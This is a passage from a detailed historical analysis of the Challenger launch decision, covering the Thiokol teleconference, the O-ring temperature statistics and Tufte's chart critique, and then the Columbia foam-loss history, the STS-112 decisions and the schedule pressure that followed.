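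Witnesses from both NASA and Thiokol agreed that Hardy also said he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objections. Mulloy testified that he could not have decided to launch without Hardy's support. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch that night by keeping to its advice against it.

The best-known remark was Mulloy's, which he said he had read in the press as "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Commission that he might have used some of those words, but that the quotation left out his argument. NASA had no launch criterion for joint temperature, he said, and Thiokol was in effect proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. With a 53°F limit, the shuttle might not fly until April, and he had wanted people to think carefully before accepting that.

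It is not clear who heard Mulloy's remark about April. He could not remember whether he had made it during Thiokol's caucus or afterwards, and he believed that only the people with him at Kennedy had heard it. McDonald, who was in the room with him, remembered similar remarks coming earlier, during the open discussion of Lund's charts. He recalled Mulloy asking when the shuttle would ever fly under such a limit and objecting to new launch criteria the night before a launch. When the Commission's staff asked Mason how the April remark had affected him, he did not deny hearing it but said such comments had made little difference to his thinking.

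For this flight, the limit meant a short wait. McDonald recalled Houston saying that morning temperatures would probably be back in the fifties by Thursday, two days after the planned launch. Mulloy was talking about how a permanent rule would affect winter launches, a real problem for the program but one that nobody had to solve that evening. Commission member Joseph Sutter told Mulloy that the April argument put Thiokol's engineers on "a little bit of a hot seat" for doing their job. Sutter thought NASA could have waited for a warmer morning and then fitted the joint improvements already under discussion.

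Hardy wrote in his statement to the Commission that the discussion was not unusual for a question of flight readiness. He and Mulloy said that they routinely challenged contractors' data, whatever the contractors concluded. But neither man could recall another case in which a contractor had advised against launching and then changed its mind.

### The caucus at Thiokol

At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately. Mulloy, Hardy and Lund thought Kilminster had made the request. McDonald told the Commission in a closed session on 10 February that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data, but two weeks later, under oath, he could not say whether NASA had asked for the reassessment or Thiokol had offered it. Mulloy denied directing Thiokol to reassess.

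Just before the line closed, McDonald asked Kilminster to consider that the leak check left the secondary ring in the right position to seal. Mulloy, Hardy and Reinartz all took this as support for launching, but McDonald testified that it was "a good news-bad news comment". The good news was that the secondary ring was in position at any temperature, and the bad news was that the primary ring was on the wrong side of its groove and would suffer more from the cold. Hardy told the Commission that any reading other than his own was "a case of convenience of memory", but he withdrew those words when Rogers objected.

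Thiokol's discussion was meant to last five minutes but took about thirty. Every site had muted its line, so nobody from NASA could hear it. Around ten engineers were in the room in Utah with the four vice presidents.

According to Boisjoly, Mason opened by saying that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Thompson walked to the managers' end of the table, put a pad of paper in front of them and sketched the joint again to show what worried him. He stopped when he saw that he was not getting through. Boisjoly then showed the managers his photographs of the soot from 51-C and 61-A and asked them not to ignore the physical evidence. He also gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. In his recollection, no engineer spoke in favor of launching that evening, though some told people later that they would have supported the decision.

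Mason remembered a more technical discussion. The managers accepted that the primary ring might move more slowly and that more gas might get past it. They then considered tests in which an O-ring had still sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, a point Mason thought had not come across clearly before. This persuaded him that the joint could tolerate more erosion than any cold flight had yet produced. He and Lund described the final discussion among the four vice presidents as calm. They said that somebody had to make a judgment because the facts did not settle the matter.

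Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, still seemed reluctant. While NASA was off the line, Mason, a Thiokol executive, asked him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mulloy testified that he had known nothing about this exchange.

Mason was asking Lund to change the basis of his answer. As head of engineering, Lund had told NASA what the data supported. The other three vice presidents already managed programs or the business, so Lund was the only one in the group whose job was to speak for the engineers. Lund then agreed to the launch. Asked later why his view had changed when he switched from an engineer's role to a manager's, he said he had felt obliged to prove that the motor would not work and was unable to.

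The managers wrote the new rationale without the engineers. Boisjoly said nobody polled him or asked him to contribute. He did not dispute the managers' right to hear an engineer's advice and decide against it, so he saw no point in doing more. He left the room "feeling badly defeated".

### The fax

Thiokol rejoined the call at about 11 p.m. Kilminster read from a handwritten page, said the company had reassessed the data and found them inconclusive, and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed. He, Mulloy and Hardy all testified that nobody answered. Boisjoly was listening and disagreed with parts of what Kilminster read, but he considered the decision made. Ben Powers, an engineer at Marshall, had told his supervisor that he shared Thiokol's original concern, but Hardy said he learned of this only after the accident.

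Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it at 11:45 p.m. Mulloy later went through its main points for the Commission:

- Colder O-rings would be harder, and harder rings would take longer to seat.
- More gas might get past the primary ring than on 51-C.
- A ring could lose about three times as much rubber as the most eroded ring on 51-C and still seal.
- If the primary ring did not seat, the secondary ring would.
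- Gas pressure would reach the secondary ring before the joint opened.
- The temperature data were not conclusive for predicting whether gas would get past the primary ring.

Kilminster had kept most of the engineers' argument, agreeing that the cold would slow the seal and might let more gas through. The recommendation to launch depended on the margin for erosion and on the secondary ring. The erosion margin was a factor of three relative to the erosion on 51-C, but smaller relative to the worst erosion found in a field joint. Managers also couldn't use it to predict how much damage a slower ring would suffer, because it measured only how much damage a ring could survive.

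His reliance on the secondary ring led to long arguments at the hearings, because NASA had officially treated the joint as having no backup since 1982. Rogers told Mulloy that the fax contradicted the official list. Mulloy and Hardy answered that the waiver covered only the period after the joint had opened, and that both rings worked at ignition. Mulloy classed the joint that night as 1R, meaning it had a backup. But when Neil Armstrong asked about the later period, Mulloy conceded that in such cold the secondary ring might not function once the joint had opened. The case for launching therefore depended on one of the rings sealing within about a sixth of a second, and Kilminster had just written that the cold would slow them.

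### McDonald's objections at Kennedy

While the line to Utah was silent, McDonald argued with Mulloy and Reinartz in the conference room at Kennedy. He believed NASA had qualified the motor for use between 40 and 90°F, and he doubted anyone had tested every part even down to 40°F. He could see why NASA questioned a limit of 53°F, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*, a Thiokol official who would not address the issue on the record similarly told the Associated Press that 40°F was within the booster's operating specifications but that temperatures in the mid-20s might have raised an additional "danger flag".

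Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which would be 55°F at launch. McDonald told him this was "asinine". Each booster held so much propellant, and the propellant insulated so well, that even several hours at 100 degrees below zero would lower the average by only a few degrees. After the accident, McDonald looked up the specification and accepted that Mulloy was right about the wording. His engineering objection was still valid, because a motor could meet the limit while the O-rings near its outer surface were far below freezing.

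McDonald also suggested launching in the late afternoon, when he expected the temperature to be 48 to 50°F. The others told him that managers had already considered this and rejected it because of poor weather or visibility at an emergency landing site across the Atlantic.

When Hardy asked for a signed recommendation, McDonald thought he would have to provide it, as the senior Thiokol official on site. He told the Commission he refused and said it would have to come from the plant. He denied press reports that his superiors had overruled him, and said he had chosen not to sign because he thought the decision belonged to the engineers who knew the problem best. He assumed they had found some reason to change their minds. Mulloy said he didn't know of anyone asking McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster signed all such documents anyway.

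McDonald kept objecting after the call ended. He said that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why NASA had launched outside the range for which the motor was qualified. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that if he were launch director, he would cancel the launch because of the O-rings, the ice on the launch pad, and the weather at sea. The booster recovery ships were facing waves of up to 30 feet and heading for shore. The NASA managers answered that these were not really his problems, but promised to pass on his concerns "in an advisory capacity".

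McDonald went to fetch the fax and came back to find Mulloy and Reinartz on the phone to Arnold Aldrich, the Level II program manager, about the recovery ships. Aldrich decided that NASA could risk losing the boosters' parachutes and some other hardware, which Mulloy valued at around a million dollars. McDonald assumed that they had discussed the O-rings before he came in, but they had not.

Reinartz gave the Commission a milder account of these exchanges. He said he had not concluded that McDonald was "completely opposed" to the launch, partly because of the comment about the secondary ring. By his account, McDonald said nothing when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and afterwards spoke only of what he would do if he were launch director. McDonald's testimony supports part of this, since he agreed that during the teleconference he "never said I was opposed to the launch". It is harder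 to see how Reinartz could have misunderstood him later, when McDonald told him in person that he would cancel.

NASA launched Challenger at 11:38 the next morning, two hours later than planned because of the ice on the pad.

### The Commission's explanation

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "at the urging of Marshall and contrary to the views of its engineers" to "accommodate a major customer".

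There is good evidence that Thiokol's managers went against their engineers after Marshall's criticism. McDonald and Boisjoly both said that they had felt pressure or sensed that their managers were under it. Lund said that Marshall had rejected his reasoning and asked Thiokol to consider other ideas. Reinartz denied that he or his staff had urged Thiokol to change its recommendation, and Mulloy and Hardy denied applying pressure. The two sides may have understood the same remarks differently. Sally Ride suggested to Hardy that Thiokol was used to him asking whether a flight was safe, and that when he questioned a decision not to fly just as hard, Thiokol might have taken this as pressure to reverse it without his realizing.

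The evidence that Thiokol wanted to please NASA as a customer is weaker. Rogers pointed out that Thiokol's contract was due for renewal, and McDonald had been at Marshall the week before for negotiations on a further contract. NASA was also looking for a second supplier of motors, and responses from interested companies were due in March. Mulloy answered that Thiokol was then the only supplier and would have won the renewal regardless. If one of its motors caused the loss of a shuttle, Thiokol would face a $10 million penalty under the contract and lose other fees. Hardy added that late in 1985 he had refused to fly a damaged motor segment that Thiokol wanted to use, so the company knew he would put safety first.

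These terms gave Thiokol a financial reason to avoid an accident, but they would not have restrained managers who had persuaded themselves that an accident was unlikely and who faced an unhappy customer that evening. However, in the testimony the Commission quoted, neither Mason nor Lund said he had agreed to the launch to please NASA. The Commission inferred that motive from the circumstances, which also fit other explanations. Mason may have believed the argument about the erosion margin, and Lund may have been unable to answer Mulloy's objections.

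Rogers asked Hardy what he would have done if Kilminster had sent the same fax but told him that all the engineers were still against the launch. "I would not have accepted it," Hardy said.

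## Was the engineers' evidence strong enough to stop the launch?

The managers' best argument that evening was flight 61-A. Its O-rings had been at 75°F, compared with 53°F on 51-C, yet it also came back with soot past two primary rings. Cold did not obviously explain the soot on 61-A, and Boisjoly had no data to quantify his concern. Mason told the Rogers Commission that in the caucus the managers discussed the fact that they "couldn't show direct correlation" with O-ring temperature.

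Boisjoly had replied that the soot was different on the two flights. On 51-C, blackened grease covered 80 degrees of arc in one joint and 110 degrees in another, and he described it as black "just like coal". On 61-A, the stain was light gray and covered only 30 to 40 degrees, according to Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), a defense of the engineers that Boisjoly wrote with the ethicist Wade Robison and two of Robison's former students.

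Boisjoly's answer was a good one. The managers were asking whether gas had got past a ring, while he was looking at how much had, which is better evidence of how long the ring took to seal. But he was comparing only two flights, and they might have differed for some other reason, such as the putty. Humid air softened it, nobody knew whether it varied from batch to batch, and nobody had approved the tests the engineers asked for.

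### The flights without damage

Both sides were arguing about flights that had come back with damage. The undamaged flights, which were the majority, are also evidence, because if cold harms the rings, they should mostly be warm launches. After the accident, the Rogers Commission compared the launch temperatures of damaged and undamaged flights. The table shows the field joints on the 23 flights whose boosters NASA recovered, using the data in Simonoff (1999), *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, a set of statistics teaching notes.

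| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage | Damaged primary O-rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 66 to 69°F | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 to 73°F | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 to 81°F | 7 | 1 | 2 |

All four flights at 63°F or below had damage. At 66°F or above, the Rogers Commission counted damage on only 3 of 20 flights. One of those 20 must be the flight whose boosters sank, so 3 of 19 is the safer count. Flight 61-A, which had looked like a counterexample to the link between cold and damage, was one of the three.

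If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 250. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because the Commission chose its 65°F dividing line after seeing the results. The Commission also went too far in calling damage below 65°F "almost a certainty" based on four flights. Even if the true rate of damage at those temperatures was only one in two, all four flights would show damage one time in 16.

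The managers probably did not see data on even the seven damaged flights. Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley wrote in their 1989 reanalysis that a plot of those seven played an important part in the teleconference. Cherry's *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo course handout, reprints the passage and the plot, in which the points form a rough U and temperature seems not to matter. But according to Simonoff, two Thiokol staff members offered a comparison of this kind only later, as an example of that night's reasoning. Robison and colleagues write that the engineers knew the O-ring temperatures for just two past flights. The argument that night was probably a cruder comparison of 51-C with 61-A.

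### What the statistics can show

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how the chance of a yes-or-no event changes with some other quantity. The event here is damage to the primary O-ring in a field joint (each shuttle had six such joints), and the quantity is the temperature *t* in degrees Fahrenheit. The fitted equation is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 *t*

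In this equation *p* is the chance of damage to any one ring, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds. At 53°F the right-hand side is −1.04, which gives odds of 0.35 and a chance of 0.26, or about one and a half damaged rings out of six. 51-C had two. At 31°F, the launch temperature that most later analyses use, the right-hand side is 1.50, which gives odds of 4.5 and a chance of 0.82, or about five rings out of six. Thiokol's engineers expected the O-rings to be at 29°F, which raises the chance to 0.85.

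Some published figures are higher. Simonoff gets 0.96 at 31°F by leaving out 61-A, a statistical outlier whose rings had blow-by but no erosion. Leaving it out would not have persuaded anyone at the teleconference, because 61-A was the flight in dispute. Another data set, which statisticians use for teaching, gives 0.99, but *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* compares that data set with the original sources and concludes that it probably counts something slightly different. The original counts again give 0.82.

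All of these figures are extrapolations far outside the data. The 23 flights covered temperatures from 53 to 81°F, and 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest. Using the equation at 31°F means assuming that the same pattern continues across that gap. Even if it does, the 95 percent confidence interval at 31°F runs from about 16 to 99 percent.

Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, called the extrapolation "enormous" and argued that logistic regression is the wrong tool for it. They proposed combining the flight record with experts' judgment of how strongly temperature affects the O-rings. This criticism is fair, and it helps the engineers' case, because a physical reason to expect slower sealing supports a forecast at 31°F better than a curve that nobody has checked below 53°F.

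Thiokol had also raised the pressure of its leak check over the same years, which could have explained the damage instead. After the accident, a committee auditing NASA's hazard analysis tested temperature and pressure together in the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*. Temperature had a statistically significant effect on erosion in the field joints, and leak-check pressure did not. The committee found this curious because the Rogers Commission had cited the higher pressure as a cause of erosion. With so few flights, pressure may still have played some part, but it does not account for the effect of the cold.

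Damage to an O-ring also did not mean the shuttle would be lost, since every flight in the table returned safely. Dalal and his coauthors estimated the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure as at least 13 percent at 31°F and at least 2 percent at 60°F. By those estimates, waiting for a 60°F day would have removed most of the danger, although a 1 in 50 chance of losing the crew is still very high.

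The National Academies committee worked through a similar calculation for 31°F, offering it only as an illustration of the method. It multiplied four chances for each joint:

- Hot gas erodes the primary ring: 0.95.
- Gas then gets past that ring: 0.29.
- The gas erodes the secondary ring: 0.29.
- The secondary ring fails: unknown, because none ever had.

If the secondary ring had a one in four chance of failing, the committee's 90 percent interval for the chance of a joint failure somewhere on the shuttle was about 1 to 12 percent. If the secondary ring was certain to fail, the interval was about 4 to 40 percent. So the answer depended largely on how the secondary ring would behave in the cold. Boisjoly and Mulloy had been arguing about this, and the flight record could not settle it.

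### Did the engineers' charts hide the pattern?

Edward Tufte, who writes about displaying data, put much of the blame on the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he found that none of the 13 charts Thiokol prepared for the teleconference showed damage against temperature for all the flights. By his count, 92 percent of the temperature data was missing. He also thought the engineers had prompted the comparison with 61-A that weakened their case by concentrating on blow-by instead of erosion, which was more common.

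Tufte drew the chart he thought the engineers should have made, a scatterplot of every flight by temperature. He scored the severity of each flight's damage, giving 51-C an 11 and 61-A a 4. With such a chart, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". Dixon largely agrees in *The Challenger Space Shuttle Disaster* and describes the data as readily available.

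Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers did not have the data. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures as part of a long list of information that might help explain the damage, and he received nothing on the list. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough, because the rings warmed and cooled slowly. When 51-C lifted off, the air was at 64°F and the O-rings were at about 53°F, so the most important cold flight would have looked mild on a plot of air temperature. To draw Tufte's chart, the engineers would have had to reconstruct the weather on the pad before each launch and calculate the ring temperatures. They had about six hours between their first meeting and the call.

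That excuses the engineers for that evening, but less so for the year before it. Robison and colleagues say the calculations would not have been worth the time when nobody thought temperature relevant. Yet Thiokol had told Marshall in February 1985 that cold made blow-by more likely. Somebody should have done the calculations after that, though not necessarily Boisjoly. The Rogers Commission, as quoted by Dixon, said a careful analysis of past flights would have revealed the correlation, and that "neither NASA nor Thiokol" had done one. Marshall's managers asked Boisjoly for numbers that their own agency could have helped to produce months earlier.

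The reply also criticizes Tufte for plotting the wrong kind of damage. The engineers worried more about blow-by than about erosion. They were right about the physics, but only two flights, 51-C and 61-A, had blow-by in the field joints, so a plot of blow-by would have had two marks and 21 blanks. Erosion was also relevant, since the National Academies committee found blow-by in 2 of the 7 field-joint rings that had eroded, but in fewer than 2 percent of the others. Tufte's broader measure of damage was therefore reasonable.

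They also seem mistaken in objecting that Tufte mixed O-ring temperatures for two flights with air temperatures for the rest. The Rogers Commission's list, which the National Academies committee reprinted, gives the same 53°F and 75°F for those two flights and labels all its figures as joint temperatures. If Tufte took his numbers from that list, they were all joint temperatures.

Their strongest argument is that the engineers did not claim to have shown a trend. In this account, the engineers knew the joint was flawed, did not fully understand why, and wanted to stay within the conditions in which it had worked. Lund's 53°F limit followed from that reasoning without any scatterplot, and Tufte himself remarked that the launch was completely outside the engineers' database. The account fits Lund's testimony but not all of Boisjoly's, because Boisjoly testified that he had also told the listeners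 that 51-C showed temperature was a factor. Once he had said that, it was fair for them to ask about 61-A.

The record from 1985 does not support Robison and colleagues' stronger claim that the engineers believed no shuttle should fly until Thiokol had fixed the joint, and that they had lost this argument with NASA in August. Ebeling held roughly that view, but Thiokol said in its August briefing that it was safe to keep flying.

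Tufte's claim that "no one would have dared" to launch after seeing his chart is a guess, and probably too confident. The chart would have made it much harder for Kilminster to write that the temperature data were not conclusive. But his case for launching rested on the erosion margin and the secondary ring. A chart of past damage would not have refuted either argument, since every damaged joint on it had held.

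### What a manager could have concluded that night

Some of the evidence against the launch came too late for anyone on the call to use. Nobody had compiled the full table of temperatures or fitted a curve to it. The investigators also learned of a danger from ice. About seven inches of rain had fallen while Challenger stood on the pad, compared with the normal two and a half. Workers taking apart the boosters from an earlier flight, STS-9, had seen water pour out of the joints. Tests after the accident confirmed that water in the joint that failed would have frozen and that the ice could have pushed the secondary ring out of position, according to a 1986 U.S. House committee report. Both sides on the call had assumed that the leak check left that ring in the correct position.

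The managers knew that cold rubber recovered slowly, that the worst blow-by in a field joint had come on the coldest flight, and that the O-rings would be about 24 degrees colder than on that flight. The best evidence for launching was a set of four ground firings, listed on one of Thiokol's charts, in which O-rings at 47 to 50°F had held. Robison and colleagues consider these firings harder on the joints than a launch, because the motor lies on its side and bounces throughout the burn. But the coldest ones took place between 1978 and 1980, when engineers were packing extra putty into the joints by hand. Even 47°F was also 18 degrees warmer than the forecast for the O-rings.

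The managers also wrongly took 61-A as a sign that temperature did not matter. Cold could make gas leaks more likely without being their only cause. The flight showed that a primary ring could let gas past at 75°F, in ordinary Florida weather. That was a reason to trust the primary rings less at every temperature, and it gave no assurance about how they would behave at 29°F.

None of this proved that the joint would fail, and no analysis could have. At the hearings, Feynman asked Boisjoly whether he had been looking for proof that the seal would fail, and Boisjoly said yes. Feynman pointed out that if Boisjoly had proved that all the joints would fail, he would have been wrong, because five of the six held.

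A reasonable manager could have seen that both sides expected the cold to slow the primary O-ring, that nobody could say by how much, and that no flight or full-scale firing had come close to the forecast temperature. That was enough to justify waiting for a warmer day, even though he could not have arrived at 13 percent or any other reliable figure.

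## How did foam loss become acceptable, and what part did the schedule play?

NASA flew shuttles with foam falling off the external tank for almost 22 years before it lost Columbia, although its own specification prohibited debris from the tank's critical zone. On the first flight, in April 1981, debris damaged Columbia so badly that technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers later said they would have struggled to clear the shuttle for launch if they had known about the "debris shower" in advance.

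Every later flight also came back with debris damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had pictures. On average, an orbiter landed with 143 marks in its tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. The Board thought foam had made most of these marks, though ice and other debris made some.

In 1986 managers still treated foam loss as a hazard. Arnold Aldrich, the Level II program manager, cited it to the Rogers Commission as an example of how carefully his program handled risk. Pieces up to a foot long had come off four or five tanks, and he said the contractor Rockwell had rightly been "very conservative" in discussing what damage was acceptable.

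### From hazard to maintenance problem

Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp. Investigators identified seven flights that lost foam there and none that lost it from the right ramp, which a pipe partly shielded from the airflow.

| Flight | Foam lost around the left ramp | What NASA did about it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Recorded an In-Flight Anomaly and closed it after repairing tiles |
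| STS-32R, January 1990 | Part of a gap up to 28 inches across | Recorded an anomaly, blamed trapped gas and added vent holes |
| STS-50, June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | Recorded two anomalies and closed them on conflicting grounds |
| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Did not notice |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Decided not to record an anomaly |
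| STS-107, January 2003 | About 1,200 cubic inches | Recorded an anomaly after losing Columbia |

The left ramp lost foam on seven of 113 missions, or about 6 percent. But only 72 missions had pictures good enough to show the ramp, so the Board put the true rate at about 10 percent. NASA found the STS-52 and STS-62 losses only in 2003, when the Board told it to review its pictures.

After STS-7, managers closed the In-Flight Anomaly because technicians had repaired the orbiter, and the paperwork did not mention correcting the foam. After STS-32R, engineers thought trapped gas had built up pressure and popped the foam off, so they made small holes in the foam to let the gas escape. Experiments for the Board later suggested that other mechanisms might cause foam loss.

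STS-50 came back with the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history, a gouge 9 inches long and half an inch deep. The Integration Office at Johnson, which dealt with how the shuttle's parts affected one another, closed its anomaly report by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk". The tank project at Marshall also closed its report, but it denied that there was a threat, stating that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue".

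The Board found that responsibility for foam loss shifted between the orbiter's managers and the tank's. The Integration Office was supposed to coordinate the projects, but the Orbiter Office usually sent nobody to its meetings.

By 1990 NASA staff had begun calling foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. In March 1992 the agency launched STS-45 with the foam anomaly from the previous mission still open, for the first time. In 1993 managers closed two more anomalies partly on the grounds that the foam loss was "in-family", or within past experience.

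STS-45 also landed with two gouges in an RCC panel on the wing's front edge, the larger nearly two inches long. Managers closed the anomaly as unexplained but "most likely orbital debris", although safety staff were still raising it two days before the launch of STS-49. Laboratory tests later found bits of steel, aluminum and titanium in the panel, but nobody established where they came from.

Engineers kept trying to reduce foam loss. When STS-87, launched in November 1997, came back with 109 marks larger than an inch, they traced the extra damage to a change in the gas used to make the machine-sprayed foam. Over the next nine missions, they thinned the foam on the affected panels and drilled vent holes in it. All nine missions shed foam, and the anomaly stayed open throughout. Managers then closed the anomaly because foam loss had fallen to an "acceptable level", which according to the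 Board was about the level of earlier flights.

NASA also had an outside estimate of the danger. In 1990 the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck put the chance of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. They attributed about 40 percent of that risk to debris, or roughly one shuttle lost in 2,500 flights. The estimate covered only the tiles, so it did not include the kind of damage that destroyed Columbia. NASA praised the study, but the Board thought the agency had never made full use of it.

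### The near loss of Atlantis in 1988

The worst tile damage before Columbia's last flight came on STS-27R, a secret military mission that Atlantis flew in December 1988. NASA's *STS-27R OV-104 Orbiter TPS Damage Review Team Summary Report Volume I* (1989) recorded 707 damage sites, 298 of them larger than an inch. Most of the damage was on the right side, where earlier flights had averaged about eight sites of that size. One tile had come off completely. It happened to cover a thick aluminum plate over an antenna, and the mission's commander, Robert Gibson, later told the Board that the heat might have burned through without the plate.

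The review team concluded, on evidence it called "predominantly circumstantial", that the debris was heat-resistant material that had broken off the nose of the right booster about 85 seconds after launch, so it was probably not foam from the tank. Tests of the booster material before that flight had given an average strength of 36 pounds per square inch, when the normal average was above 100. Foam hit Columbia at a similar point in its ascent, about 82 seconds after launch.

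NASA replaced the booster material that was probably the source of this debris with a better one, and closed the matter before the next mission. But the review team had also warned about debris in general. It found "a general lack of awareness" of how easily debris damaged the tiles, and wrote that large debris could lead to Criticality 1 conditions, meaning the possible loss of the shuttle. The team recommended that the program look for design changes to eliminate debris, and thought the external tank in particular could be improved. It also found that attention to tile damage rose and fell with the severity of the damage, and that better records would make trends easier to follow.

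The Board noted that in 1988 Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage on the second day, using a camera on the shuttle's robot arm, whereas in 2003 managers chose not to look. But *Legendary commander tells story of shuttle's close call* (Harwood, 2009) reports that the 1988 inspection achieved little. Gibson saw the damage on the monitor and thought, "we are going to die". Because the mission was secret, the crew had to encrypt the video, which reached the ground as one grainy frame about every three seconds. Engineers decided that the marks were only lights and shadows. Mission Control told the crew that the damage was no worse than on other flights, without explaining how it had reached that conclusion.

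Gibson did not believe this, but he did not argue much. He told Harwood that he had probably been "remiss" in not questioning the engineers further, and that he should have proposed sending clear, unencrypted pictures. He said this more than twenty years later, after the loss of Columbia, but his crewmate Mike Mullane gave a similar account in a memoir. If they are right, NASA had already misjudged serious damage once because people on the ground had poor pictures of it.

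### The decision after STS-112

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds after Atlantis lifted off on STS-112, a corner of the left bipod ramp came off. It hit the ring attaching one of the boosters to the tank and tore a hole about four inches wide and three inches deep in the ring's insulation. The working group that studied launch pictures recommended recording an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier bipod loss it had noticed.

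The Program Requirements Control Board, a panel of shuttle managers chaired by program manager Ron Dittemore, turned the recommendation down. Linda Ham, who would lead the Mission Management Team during Columbia's flight, attended the meeting. Dittemore assigned the tank project an "action" instead of an anomaly, asking it to find the cause and propose a remedy. The answer was due on 5 December, although the next mission, STS-113, was to launch on 10 November. The due date then slipped until after the planned return of Columbia's mission, STS-107, so two more missions would fly before the tank project had to explain the foam loss.

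By the Board's own account, NASA had launched STS-45 with a foam anomaly open and had flown nine missions while working on the STS-87 problem. The Board's word "unprecedented" is therefore too strong for scheduling missions before the STS-112 foam loss was explained. This time, managers assigned an action instead of recording an anomaly, which was new. They therefore did not have to justify each launch until the problem was resolved, as an anomaly would have required. The documents for Columbia's Flight Readiness Review did not discuss the STS-112 foam loss, and the rules did not require them to.

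### The case for flying again

The tank project had to brief the Flight Readiness Review for STS-113 on 31 October. Jerry Smelser, the project's manager, presented two slides. According to the first, foam loss had "never been a 'Safety of Flight' issue" and more than 100 tanks had flown with only three documented cases of significant loss from a bipod ramp. The second gave the reasons for flying. The table lists these reasons in order, along with objections to them. Some of the objections are the Board's, and others follow from the slide itself.

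| Reason on the slide | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Workers had finished the ramps in the same way since STS-54 | This was false, because the ramp design had changed from tank 76 onward |
| Foam loss had "not yet" caused safety-of-flight damage in 112 flights | Earlier pieces had hit less vulnerable places or done less harm, which did not limit what the next one could do |
| Design, process and equipment had not changed over the last 60 tanks | This was also false, and an unchanged ramp would have been as likely to fail again |
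| Everyone who worked on the ramps, including those on tanks 115 and 116, had over 20 years' experience | Tank 115 was the one that had just lost its foam |
| Applying the foam involved craftsmanship and validated processes | The same processes had produced the ramp that failed |
| Inspection, process control and later handling had not changed | The existing checks had not prevented the loss |
| The chance of losing ramp foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights" | It was therefore just as high as before |
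| The tank was safe to fly, with "no added risk" | This compared the next flight with earlier ones and did not show that either was safe |

Only the second reason dealt with what the foam might do to the orbiter, and it relied on no shuttle having yet been lost this way. Feynman had criticised the same reasoning about the O-rings. None of the other reasons included a cause for the foam loss on STS-112 or a calculation of the damage a similar piece could do to a wing.

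NASA's safety office at headquarters estimated a 99 percent probability that the same area would not shed foam again, although nobody had changed anything since STS-112. The office based this on the rate of bipod losses over 61 flights, treating the left and right ramps as equally likely to fail. One loss from 122 ramps is a rate of 0.8 percent, which gives the 99 percent figure.

The calculation had three faults. No one had ever seen the right ramp lose foam, so counting it roughly halved the apparent risk. The analysts also started their count after the previous known loss, which left out STS-7, STS-32R and STS-50. Finally, they treated flights without usable pictures as flights without foam loss. Even without the two losses that NASA discovered later, there were four known losses in about 71 flights with usable pictures, or nearly 6 percent. At the Board's rate of 10 percent, the chance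 of at least one loss in the next two flights was about 1 in 5.

The Board called the estimate a "sleight-of-hand effort" to make the probability look low. All three faults made the risk look smaller, but the Board cited no evidence that the analysts meant to mislead.

At the review, Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety at headquarters, questioned both the rationale in Smelser's slides and the hazard report behind it. Paul Shack, a Johnson engineering manager, later wrote that the tank project had been "severely wire brushed" for claiming that foam had never been a safety issue, and that O'Connor had asked for a hazard assessment. These challenges fit poorly with the Board's remark elsewhere that managers accepted the rationale "with little question".

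In response to the challenge, the participants agreed only to change foam loss's label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk", and managers signed the certificate for STS-113. By NASA's definition, an accepted risk had to be understood and unlikely to recur. Foam loss met neither condition, because the tank project was still looking for the cause and the ramp had just failed again. Engineers did not alter the tanks for the next two flights or update the hazard report. No NASA procedure required anyone to redo a hazard analysis after an anomaly.

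STS-113 launched at night and NASA got no pictures of the ramp, so nobody knows whether the ramp lost foam. The Board considered flying that mission one of the decisions most directly linked to the loss of Columbia, because it gave managers a recently approved argument that foam loss was tolerable. Several NASA managers later said that accepting this argument had been a serious error.

### The 19 February deadline

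While managers were considering the STS-112 foam, they were also trying to keep to a plan to launch Node 2 on 19 February 2004, more than a year later. Node 2 was a section of the International Space Station that would complete the core of the American part. The station was over budget and behind schedule. In November 2001 a task force had recommended limiting the shuttle to four station flights a year to save money, and the shuttle program calculated that Node 2 could fly by the February 2004 date at this rate.

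The task force also proposed that the government review NASA's performance after two years before deciding whether to expand the station. Sean O'Keefe, then deputy director of the White House budget office, told Congress that the administration would do this. If NASA failed, he said, anything beyond the core station was "not an option". A week later President George W. Bush nominated him to run NASA. The Board described NASA as being on probation.

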